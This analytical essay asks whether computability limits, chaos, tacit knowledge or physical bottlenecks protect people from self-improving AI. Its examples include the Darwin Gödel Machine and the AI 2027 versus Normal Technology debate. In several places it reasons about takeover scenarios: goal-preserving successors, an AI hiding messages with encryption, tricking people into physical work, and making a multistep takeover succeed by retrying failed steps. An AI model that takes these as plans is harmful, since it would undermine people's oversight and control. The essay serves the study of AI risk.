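Their machine is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. Only the program changes, while the language model stays fixed. The agent starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round goes as follows.

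1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents that have scored well and have few descendants.
2. That agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

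Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two collections of tasks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. They also tested the best agents with other language models and on whichever collection had not been used to develop them.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
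| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The useful changes were fairly ordinary, such as editing files more precisely, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. Twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored worse than its parent but led to better ones later. A Gödel machine would have had to prove in advance that accepting those worse versions was worthwhile.

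Testing can exaggerate an improvement. The same tasks helped to select the agents and to score them, which favours lucky agents. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% of the full collection. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the score on the full collection still more than doubled.

The method was also expensive, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The best agent still fell short of the leading commercial ones. The system could not change its rules for choosing parents or retrain its language model.

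Later systems have removed some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some can now edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes one that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden test, which makes lucky results less of a problem. It also cites a score of 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, but that system used a different language model, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from better self-improvement.

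The experiments show that a program can make useful improvements to itself without proving anything about them. They don't measure how much faster AI research as a whole is getting. Researchers also need ideas, computing power and time to run experiments, and a better coding agent helps with only part of that.

### Does a better machine have to be of a higher class?

Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argues that computability theory rules out an endless series of ever more intelligent machines. He made this argument in a 2012 article and again in Mind Matters' podcast episode *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022).

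Logicians sort machines into classes by what they can compute. Ordinary computers form one class, and an imaginary computer with a halting oracle would belong to a higher one. No machine can build a machine of a higher class. Bringsjord therefore concludes that only speed could increase in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. He doesn't think speed is intelligence, since nobody judges Aristotle's intelligence by how quickly he worked.

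Bringsjord is right about the classes. If one program writes another, an ordinary program can run the first and then the second. The second program therefore can't solve any problem that no ordinary program can solve.

But a machine can become much more powerful without moving to a higher class. A chess program from 1960 belongs to the same class as Deep Blue. The first and last agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also belong to the same class, although the last solves more than twice as many tasks as the first.

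A machine can improve within a class by finding better methods as well as by running on faster hardware. Suppose a program has to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million names. Reading from the top can take a million steps. If the program instead looks at the middle name, discards the half that can't contain the right one, and repeats, it needs only about 20 steps.

Speed matters in a contest too, whether or not it counts as intelligence. It seems to have helped AI systems out-argue elite debaters.

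Some of Bringsjord's other claims in the podcast are easier to test. He said that no machine could turn a single sentence into a coherent 500-word story, except perhaps by plagiarism, and that no AI system had made a meaningful contribution to mathematics. Language models, which still belong to the same class as the computers of 2022, now write such stories routinely, and one has disproved a conjecture by Erdős.

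### Would a cautious machine hold back?

The lack of a guarantee might still protect people if a machine refused to build a successor it could not verify. A machine with a goal has a reason to be careful, because a successor with a different goal might work against it.

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of achieving its goal on its own. A more capable successor would have a 60% chance if it kept the same goal, but there is a 20% chance that it would not keep it. Building the successor therefore gives the system a 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% chance of success, so it should build it. A system that already had a 50% chance would do better not to. The lack of a guarantee that a successor will keep the same goal therefore restrains a system with a good chance of success more than one with a poor chance.

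Small risks also add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of changing the goal, the chance that the goal survives 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A machine that expected to rewrite itself thousands of times would have good reason to want something close to proof that each rewrite preserves its goal. It could also make fewer changes, or keep its older versions and compare the new ones with them.

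People can't count on this kind of caution, however, because it requires a machine that has a lasting goal and recognises the danger to that goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't consider that danger and keeps any version that can still edit code. If developers were competing, those whose systems relied on tests would probably get ahead of those whose systems waited for proofs.

### No program can recognise every harmful program

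People would also like a guarantee that a powerful AI system is harmless before they run it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will cause harm. The proof works like the one about programs that compute squares, except that the new program runs an arbitrary program, without letting it affect the outside world, and does something harmful if that program halts. A checker that was always right about harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

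Panigrahy and Sharan's result about harmful states is similar, but it also produces a harmless program that a particular accurate checker can never certify.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can compute whether a superintelligent machine will harm people. They assume that such a machine could simulate any Turing machine, and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. But an ordinary laptop can also simulate any Turing machine, within the limits of its memory. The program in the proof is hard to judge because it runs an arbitrary program and then causes harm if that program stops. A superintelligent machine could behave this way but might never do so. The theorem doesn't show that any particular AI system is as hard to judge as the program in the proof.

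Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that none of them will start a nuclear war, and are confident in practice that none will. They doubt that people could be as confident about superintelligence, partly because programs that learn can change their behaviour. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on Turing's theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argued that judging a superintelligent machine must be harder than judging the tiny programs in the busy beaver game. In 2016, about 40 of those programs, Turing machines with five states, seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Judging a superintelligent machine probably is harder, but researchers have since proved whether each five-state machine halts, so those 40 cases were difficult but not impossible.

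A checker would also face a problem unrelated to halting, because whether an output harms anyone depends on the world as well as on the program. The command "open valve 3" may be safe in one factory and deadly in another, and nobody could tell which by studying the program that issued it.

### Is perfect alignment impossible?

Alignment means getting AI systems to act according to human values. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, claim to prove that full alignment is mathematically impossible for any system that can carry out every possible computation. The journal *PNAS Nexus* published a version of their paper in April 2026.

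The appendix *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution* argues that an AI system working within a formal framework will meet statements that are true but unprovable there. The system must then rely on rules of thumb or outside data, which makes its behaviour unpredictable. A system limited to arithmetic with addition alone would be predictable but too weak for general intelligence. The appendix concludes that nobody can fully control a system strong enough for general intelligence.

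This argument doesn't show that unprovable statements lead to uncontrolled actions. Suppose an AI system orders drugs for a hospital. Its orders are very unlikely to depend on whether a Gödel sentence is true, and if it can't settle a question, it can order the usual amount or ask a pharmacist. Its designers can decide in advance what it should do when it is uncertain.

Unpredictable behaviour isn't necessarily misaligned either. A chess player usually can't predict Stockfish's next move, but he can predict that it will be legal. And a system that can carry out every computation can still run programs that are easy to understand. Programmers can write any program in Python, including one line that prints the date.

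*Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, an article from King's College London, where senior author Hector Zenil works, says the result makes "perfect guaranteed alignment" impossible. This claim is easier to defend if it means that no method can correctly certify every possible AI system. But a system can behave well without a guarantee, just as a program can run forever without anyone being able to prove it. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* goes further and suggests that, if the researchers are right, people who think alignment is achievable in principle are pursuing a target that doesn't exist.

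Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose building many AI systems with different goals, so that they keep one another in check. ScienceBlog reports that the team ran ten debates between language models on ethical subjects such as euthanasia. Open models changed their opinions more than commercial ones. The team takes this as a sign that a mixed group is less likely to settle on one harmful view.

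But the same theorems apply to this remedy. A single program could simulate a group of AI systems, so predicting the group is no easier in general than predicting one program. If the lack of a guarantee is a reason not to rely on one system, it is also a reason not to rely on the group. The remedy might still work, but ten debates are very little evidence about systems that control money or machinery.

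In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) reach the more modest overall conclusion that limits of Gödel's kind rule out a 100% guarantee of security. They list dozens of claimed limits and note how well each has been proved. They mark the theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice as proven. For the claim that AI is uncontrollable, they cite Yampolskiy's own earlier work, but they mark the proof as not rigorous and as holding only "under degenerate conditions".

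### Building only what people can check

People can run only the programs they have managed to check, and can write programs with checking in mind, so nobody has to check every possible program. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects code that it cannot confirm is free of certain memory mistakes, and some programmers have checked their programs for much more than that.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of the computer's memory. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4's code does exactly what its specification requires, and a computer checked every step. The proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly.

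Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because the researchers had to prove something about only one program, which they had designed to make the proof possible. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof still took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for a program as long as the original Bun would take more than 1,200 person-years.

AI systems may make it much easier to prove statements about programs, since they can already write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check. As in mathematics, people would still have to check that the proven statement is the one they care about.

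Alfonseca and colleagues rejected this approach for superintelligence because, they argued, formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligent machine would use a language that can express any computation and would take in data about the whole world.

The point about languages is not convincing, because the seL4 researchers wrote their kernel mostly in C, which is also a general-purpose language. Checking a particular program depends on whether it has a structure that people can reason about. Large neural networks mostly lack one, because training produces billions of numbers and no explanation of what each is for.

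The point about the world is stronger, because any proof needs an exact definition to work from. The seL4 researchers could state exactly what a kernel should do to the computer's memory, but nobody can write an equally exact definition of "harms no one".

Haider quotes a similar objection by Klein from 2015, that if you want a system to behave in truly unexpected ways, "then by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". This is too strong as a general rule, because a program can be surprising in some ways and completely reliable in others. Suppose an AI system chooses the doses for a drug pump, and a short program reduces any dose above five millilitres to five. Engineers could prove that the software never requests more than five millilitres, even if they didn't understand how the AI system chooses. They would not have proved that four millilitres is the right dose for a particular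 patient.

People can get guarantees about small programs and about precisely defined properties of larger ones. They can't currently get a guarantee that a large language model will never do serious harm. The difficulty comes mostly from the models' size and the lack of a definition of harm. Because of the theorems, no future tool will remove the difficulty for every program at once.

### One success or no failures

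Someone trying to improve a program needs only one good change, while someone vetting a program needs to know that it won't cause a disaster. The same amount of testing can therefore be plenty for improving a program but far too little for vetting it.

Suppose that only one in 20 changes to an AI system improves it, and that a developer can reliably identify the improvements by testing. If the developer tries 80 independent changes, the chance that at least one is an improvement is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%. The other changes waste some time and computing power, but the developer can throw them away.

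Now suppose the system does something dangerous in one out of every 10,000 situations. An inspector who tests it in 1,000 random situations has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. If people then use the system a million times, they should expect about 100 dangerous actions. A proof could rule these out, but for many programs the inspector will not find one.

Being unable to check a program fully doesn't always favour machines. People who looked for a flaw in the Go program KataGo needed to find only one, while a machine that insisted on a proof before building a successor might never build it. But a machine can rely on tests instead, and it may lose little if it can discard the successors that fail. People who want to prevent a takeover can't simply discard a failure, because they may be unable to undo it.

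People could refuse to run any powerful AI system they haven't been able to verify, but they would have to do without the useful work that unverified systems can do. If only one company followed this rule, it would lose customers to competitors that released their systems after ordinary testing.

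## Which other limits could leave people with an advantage?

Someone who doubts that machines will ever take over can argue from limits other than Gödel's and Turing's. Machines need time to calculate, and they can't forecast everything. They have to wait for experiments and building materials, and they may lack skills that people learn by having bodies and living among others.

People gain from a limit only if it restricts machines more than it restricts people. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online essay, considers a mind with any amount of computing power, bound only by the laws of physics, and notes that the mind's limits would also apply to anything less intelligent. So people's advantage has to come from something they have and machines lack, such as laboratories, hands or legal authority.

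### Problems that take too long

Suppose a van has to visit 30 places and return to its starting point by the shortest route. A program that measured a billion routes a second would need about 140 trillion years to try them all. A method from the 1960s, which finds the best routes through small groups of places and uses them to find the best routes through larger groups, needs about a quarter of an hour at the same speed. But each extra place roughly doubles the work, so 60 places would take more than 100,000 years. Most computer scientists believe that every method for solving this problem exactly becomes impractically slow on some large cases.

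A slightly longer route is good enough for the van's owner. If a detour is never shorter than going direct, a fast method from 1976 guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, and ordinary programs usually do much better. Finding the shortest route is also slow only in some cases. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that people can solve some versions of this problem, and in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points.

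The amount of computation needed to find an answer does protect people where an almost correct answer is useless. A 128-bit encryption key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a key with one wrong digit won't decrypt the message. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. This protection assumes that no shortcut exists, and it doesn't help somebody whose key has been stolen. An AI system could also use encryption to hide its messages from people.

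Cost doesn't favour people in general, because they face the same hard problems and calculate far more slowly.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow roughly exponentially. The weather is the usual example. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If today's measurement is wrong by ε, the forecast for t days ahead is wrong by

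ε × 2^(t/2).

Let δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The forecast reaches that limit after T days, when ε × 2^(T/2) = δ, so

T = 2 × log₂(δ/ε).

If the measurement error is 0.1 degrees and the tolerance is 3.2 degrees, the error can double five times, which gives a horizon of ten days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate allow about ten more doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and add about 20 days. Measurements a million times more accurate add about 40 days. Adding a whole year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate.

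Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the general formula, T = (1/λ) × log(δ/Cε), where λ is the rate at which errors grow and C is a constant. Because T grows only with the logarithm of precision, even a vastly more precise forecaster can predict only a little further ahead. The formula probably overestimates how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted, because small-scale errors double faster than large ones.

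Ganguly also argues that no AI system can work out its own forecast horizon in every case. His proof is only a sketch, because it relies on a link to the halting problem but doesn't construct the program needed to establish it. In practice, a forecaster can estimate its horizon by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

No amount of intelligence removes this limit on planning, but much of what people do doesn't depend on long forecasts. Suppose a satellite's distance from its intended path doubles every two days. Its controllers can measure its position to within 100 metres, so each day they push it back to within 100 metres of the path. A day later it is at most about 140 metres off, and they push it again. They can do this for years without forecasting more than a day ahead. The controllers of the James Webb Space Telescope do something similar to keep it from drifting away from the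 point in space it circles.

Steering requires frequent measurements and enough force to correct errors. If the satellite's controllers could act only once every 30 days, an error of 100 metres would double 15 times and grow to about 3,300 kilometres. Nobody can steer the weather, because nobody can apply enough force. Some actions, such as releasing a virus, can't be corrected once taken, and a machine that needed one to go exactly to plan would be taking a large risk.

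Chaos favours whoever can observe and respond more quickly. That will often be a machine, especially if its opponent is a group that makes decisions slowly. People's advantage, where they have one, is that they control most of the things a machine would need to influence a chaotic system.

### Minds and societies as complex systems

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that unpredictability rules out human-level AI altogether. Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, sets out their argument in eight steps. The main ones are these:

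1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
3. The brain is a complex system, and such systems can't be modelled well enough to predict them.
4. So no machine can equal human intelligence, let alone exceed it.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if, among other things, averaging over it loses information and its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. A conversation is like this, since a remark today may depend on a quarrel ten years ago. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. According to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), they even deny that anyone could engineer a machine to match a crow's cognitive performance.

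Rapaport objects that they claim a mathematical impossibility without proving it, whereas Turing proved that the halting problem is unsolvable. They show at most that nobody can model the brain with, in their own words, "existing" or "known" mathematics. To rule out new mathematics, they appeal to the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

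His objection to the first two steps is more damaging. Landgrebe and Smith want predictions so exact that they ask for self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. People don't drive that reliably, and a car that had fewer serious accidents would be an improvement. People also act successfully in a complex world with very incomplete models of one another, so it isn't clear why a machine would have to predict that world exactly. Rapaport adds that a machine might still rule the world even if it failed to understand a pun.

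Landgrebe and Smith also argue that any approximation of a complex system must fail because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport reads this as a point about how much computation is needed, but it sounds more like a description of chaos, in which small errors grow rapidly. If so, regularly correcting the approximation with new observations is at least a partial answer, as it is for the people who live in the same unpredictable societies.

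Their best point is that a program that learns from examples needs ones that resemble what it will meet later, and that conversations don't come from any fixed distribution that could supply them. This dependence on similar examples is a real weakness of machine learning, as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones showed.

But their conclusion has held up poorly. They wrote that one could not "even begin to collect" enough data to train a network that replies appropriately in any conversation. In Digital Trends' *Why AI will never rule the world*, Landgrebe recalled telling customers who wanted chatbots that "they won't work". By 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did reply appropriately, though he denied that it understood anything. Chatbots have since out-argued elite debaters, and the engineers who built them did so without writing down equations for the brain.

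Smith gave Digital Trends a different reason not to fear the power of machines. He said a machine can't have a will, so it can't have an evil will, and the only thing to fear is the people who use it. His argument has the same gap as the argument from understanding, because a program that locks a hospital out of its own computers endangers patients whether or not it has a will.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

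The computer scientist Peter Denning makes a related argument in *Turing's Mistake*, a book announced in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can't put it into words. His examples are common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. A computer can process only what somebody has encoded in a physical form, and Denning argues that nobody can encode tacit knowledge.

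Denning's evidence includes the Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat started in the 1980s to compile the facts that make up common sense. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, and he notes that they were still not enough to make programs into experts. Denning also mentions virtuoso violinists, who can't tell a pupil how they produce beautiful music.

Cyc is good evidence that people can't simply dictate what they know, but weaker evidence about machines that learn for themselves. Go champions couldn't fully explain how they judged a position either, and Go programs acquired better judgement by playing millions of games. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own, which people won't be able to read. So the barrier he describes doesn't stop a machine from acquiring a skill without being told how.

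Physical skills may be a better example of a human advantage. A program can practice Go by playing against itself all night, but a robot learning to repair pipes has to practice on real pipes and will break some of them. People can already do this work, so a machine that needed pipes repaired would have to hire people, trick them into doing it or build robots.

Denning doesn't find his own argument reassuring. He thinks networks of AI agents will probably develop an intelligence that falls short of human general intelligence but can still cause people severe problems. He considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines. If machines can't pick up what people leave unsaid, it may also be impossible to align them reliably with what people want. Their lack of human understanding would then make them more dangerous, because they would carry out instructions in ways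 no person would have thought of. This is hard to reconcile with Smith's view that there is nothing to fear.

### Limits outside the machine

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on what machines can't do. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. They argue that power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", is what matters, and that intelligence alone doesn't provide it. Companies have to turn a new capability into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

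Later that year, in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argued that self-improvement wouldn't remove these obstacles, because an AI system that redesigns itself hasn't changed anything outside itself. They gave the example of air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century although everybody can see the harm in the delay.

Machines are also limited by the need for experiments. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads before they could collect the data for the next. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies restrict for good reasons.

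Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, of which researchers spend three on thinking and seven on making and testing compounds. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast reduces the three years to 11 days, but the project still takes just over seven years. The machine can save more time by choosing its experiments well. If the seven years consist of seven one-year trials in a row, and a better theory makes four of them unnecessary, the project takes about three years. The machine may also be able to run trials side by side, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

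People face the same delays when they do research, but they have the advantage of owning the laboratories, mines, chip factories and power stations, and can refuse to let a machine use them. To operate without people, an AI system would have to replace all of these, and it would need people's cooperation while it built the replacements. This is probably the sceptic's strongest argument. But people can sell or give away what they own, and owning it offers little protection against harm that needs only software.

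### Are the limits really so strict?

AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself very quickly, replies to the essay point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that self-driving cars have progressed slowly because current systems need so much data, while some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. A machine that learned as efficiently would not need two decades. This is a good answer about driving, but it applies less to drug trials, where the delay comes from how long patients' bodies take to respond.

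Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that caution slows the adoption of AI. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They found that organisations making important decisions about people still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods. AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. It also notes that in 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and that millions of people kept asking it questions once it was back.

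In the group's scenario, the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can adopt their own models at once. The group accepts that factories would be slower, because somebody has to build robots and refit the buildings, but it expects superintelligent systems to help by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. There is little direct evidence that they could do this, since the persuasion experiments did not test it.

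*AI is not normal technology* makes a simpler objection, that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not dispute this logic, since they describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. They want people to keep the limits in place, for example by monitoring AI systems and restricting what those systems can access. AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful for systems near the human level, but doubts that they would hold against much more capable ones. These limits protect people only while people maintain them, and a company in a hurry may decide to drop them.

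### Claims that evidence can test

Gödel's theorem is true whether or not machines ever run every bank and army, so nobody can use it to predict whether they will. The other arguments lead to predictions that people can check. If no machine can hold an appropriate conversation, chatbots will fail. If the physical world is the main obstacle, AI should advance much faster in mathematics and software than in medicine and manufacturing.

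Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions look less safe than they did in 2025, because one AI system has won a forecasting tournament and another has raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. But winning a tournament is not the same as beating a trained team, and making a small gift to charity probably doesn't go against the donor's interests.

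They also stress that human ability includes the use of tools, and that AI is one of them. A fair test would therefore compare an AI system working alone with a team of people who use AI. This comparison makes their prediction harder to refute, but it is sensible for a struggle over power, as long as the team's AI systems keep working for the team.

The two camps have since written down what they agree on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone develops and deploys it within the next decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for the development of strong AGI.

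Both camps expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction already looks doubtful for mathematics, where an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős in 2026, although people still chose the problem and checked the proof. It looks more likely to hold for laboratory sciences, roughly as one would expect if experiments are the obstacle.

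They also agreed that AI systems might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029, because unusual errors are so hard to eliminate. This unreliability could protect people from a machine that had to carry out a long plan. If a plan has 200 steps and the machine gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. But if the machine can detect a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, the plan's chance of success rises to about 98%. Researchers can measure how often AI systems detect and repair their own mistakes, but it is harder to know in advance how many steps of a takeover would allow a second try.
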